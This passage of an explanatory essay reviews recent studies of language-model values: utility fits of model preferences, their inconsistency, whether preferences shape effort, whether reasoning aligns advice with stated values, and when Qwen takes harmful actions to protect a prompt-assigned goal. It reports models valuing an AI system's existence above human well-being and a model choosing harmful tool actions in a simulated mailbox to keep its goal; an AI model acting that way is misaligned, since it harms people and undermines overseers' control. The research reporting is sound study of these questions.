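Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. Each outcome $x$ then got an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible:

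$$P(\text{model chooses } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the gap between two outcomes' utilities into a probability. If $x$ has an average utility of 1 and $y$ has an average of 0, both with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time.

A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1 percent. As models got larger, their preferences became more consistent and more alike from one model to another. These included some that no developer is likely to have wanted, such as valuing an AI system's existence above human well-being.

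The growing similarity in larger models' preferences could mean that final goals converge as intelligence increases, as Taylor's diagonality thesis claims, but it could also arise because larger models have learned more from much the same internet text. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need equally capable models trained on very different text. Emergent misalignment is already evidence against the idea that capability keeps values stable, since training on a few thousand examples can greatly change a capable model's values.

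In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the preferences are as consistent as Mazeika and colleagues thought. A utility function can fit a set of choices without predicting new ones. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Models then compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. Improving an option should never make a model choose it less often. Averaged over 16 versions of models, only 59.5 percent of the comparisons met this standard from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Yet the models could usually tell which version of an outcome was more attractive, putting two steps of the same ladder in the right order 97 percent of the time.

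Consistency didn't rise steadily with size. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25, 54 and 41 percent. With reasoning, they scored 58, 74 and 59 percent. Reasoning before answering helped more than size did in this family, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80 to 71 percent.

The test is too strict because a model fails if it chooses one step 50 percent of the time and the next 48 percent, even if the overall trend is clearly upward, as it was in about three-quarters of the comparisons. It is also too lenient, because a model passes if its rate never falls, even if it chooses every step equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80 percent, and its rates were notably flat. The exact percentages therefore don't mean very much. Still, the reversals are hard to explain if each model has a single fixed ranking of outcomes. Consistency was lowest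 for religion and personal freedom and highest for saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the disagreements among the people who wrote their training text.

### Whether a preferred outcome changes what a model does

If someone offered the paperclip program a ton of paperclips for winning an essay competition, it would write the best essay it could. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a similar test on seven language models. They worked out each model's ranking of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and could then predict 94 percent of its further choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told it which outcome a sponsor would fund if it won. The prompts came in pairs, one with an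 outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other with an outcome from the bottom third.

Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the better outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, because when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time.

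The models did respond to some outcomes. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, their work got worse, and the judges preferred it to work done without a sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The models' own rankings of outcomes, however consistent, made no difference to their work. An agent works towards its final goal when it gets the chance, so these rankings probably don't describe final goals. The models could still have final goals that were not on anyone's list of outcomes.

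### Whether reasoning brings actions into line with values

Reasoning made some models' preferences more consistent. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tests whether it also makes models act on the values they profess, using 4,941 new situations in which someone asks for advice. For each situation, a model first stated whether good advice should encourage or discourage each of ten values, such as security, achievement and tradition. It then gave the advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning, and another language model judged which values the advice promoted. The table shows the agreement between stated values and advice in 500 of the situations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.3.

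| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning lowered the agreement in three of the four models and slightly raised it in the fourth. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback taught it to keep its final answers socially safe.

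These results may not apply to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, because here the prompt dictated the four steps. A mismatch also isn't always a failure, since someone who thinks carefully about a friend's problem may decide that security matters less than they first said, and Petersen would call that learning. Still, if reasoning reliably led models to act on their values, the results should have shown more than a small improvement in one of the four models.

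Checking the final advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. In one version, a group of programs compared GPT-4o's answer with its stated values and rewrote the answer where they differed, which raised agreement from 0.451 to 0.577. Correcting the reasoning left agreement at 0.444. The successful method keeps the values in an explicit list, much as the paperclip program keeps its goal on one line, and another part of the system enforces them. The same method would presumably enforce a different list just as easily.

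### Giving a model a goal in its prompt

Companies that use language models as agents usually describe the agent's goal in the prompt. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether it matters which goal that is. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 252 choices in which it could keep its goal only by doing something harmful. The choices combined 14 goals with 18 harms. In separate questions, the model had compared the goals with one another and the harms with one another, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. The researchers then tried to predict how strongly the model would lean towards the harmful action:

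$$\text{lean towards harm} \approx \alpha + \beta_G \times \text{importance} - \beta_H \times \text{severity}$$

This formula explained 56 percent of the variation in choices that the researchers had not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23 percent, and severity alone 30 percent. So the model's behaviour depended on which goal it had, and it was more willing to do harm for a goal it rated as important.

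Changing the goal in a prompt therefore has a different effect from changing AIXI's reward. An AIXI with a new reward would take the severity of a harm into account only if it affected the reward, and it would protect a trivial goal as firmly as a vital one. Qwen weighed the goal it was given against the harm, using standards it had learned in training. If told to maximise paperclips, it would do so only as far as those standards allowed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly says that learned values keep guiding a model in the background, whatever the user asks for.

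But those standards allowed considerable harm. The researchers set 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenes and changed only how the model had to respond. When the model chose between two labels, the probability of the harmful option was 38 percent. It chose harm 48 percent of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74 percent of the time when it had to issue a command to a software tool. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a harmful step towards a goal could never seem plausible to a language model.

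The model was less likely to do harm when it had to work out the situation for itself. In a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in 45 percent of runs when the prompt stated that this was the only way to keep its goal. The rate fell to 25 percent when the model had to infer this from open messages, and to 3 percent when it also had to find the messages. In 84 percent of the runs in that last version, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused to. The rate was therefore low mostly because the model didn't reach the decision. A more capable model would probably reach it more often, and we can't tell from this experiment what it would then choose.

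Even if every language model weighed harms in this way, an agent built from one need not. Someone could use Qwen as Armstrong uses his oracle, asking it only what each action would lead to and having a separate program choose between the actions by counting paperclips. The goal would then be written in separate code again. The model's learned values could still affect the result by distorting its predictions, as they distorted the price of the nurse's watch, but they would no longer determine which outcome counted as best.
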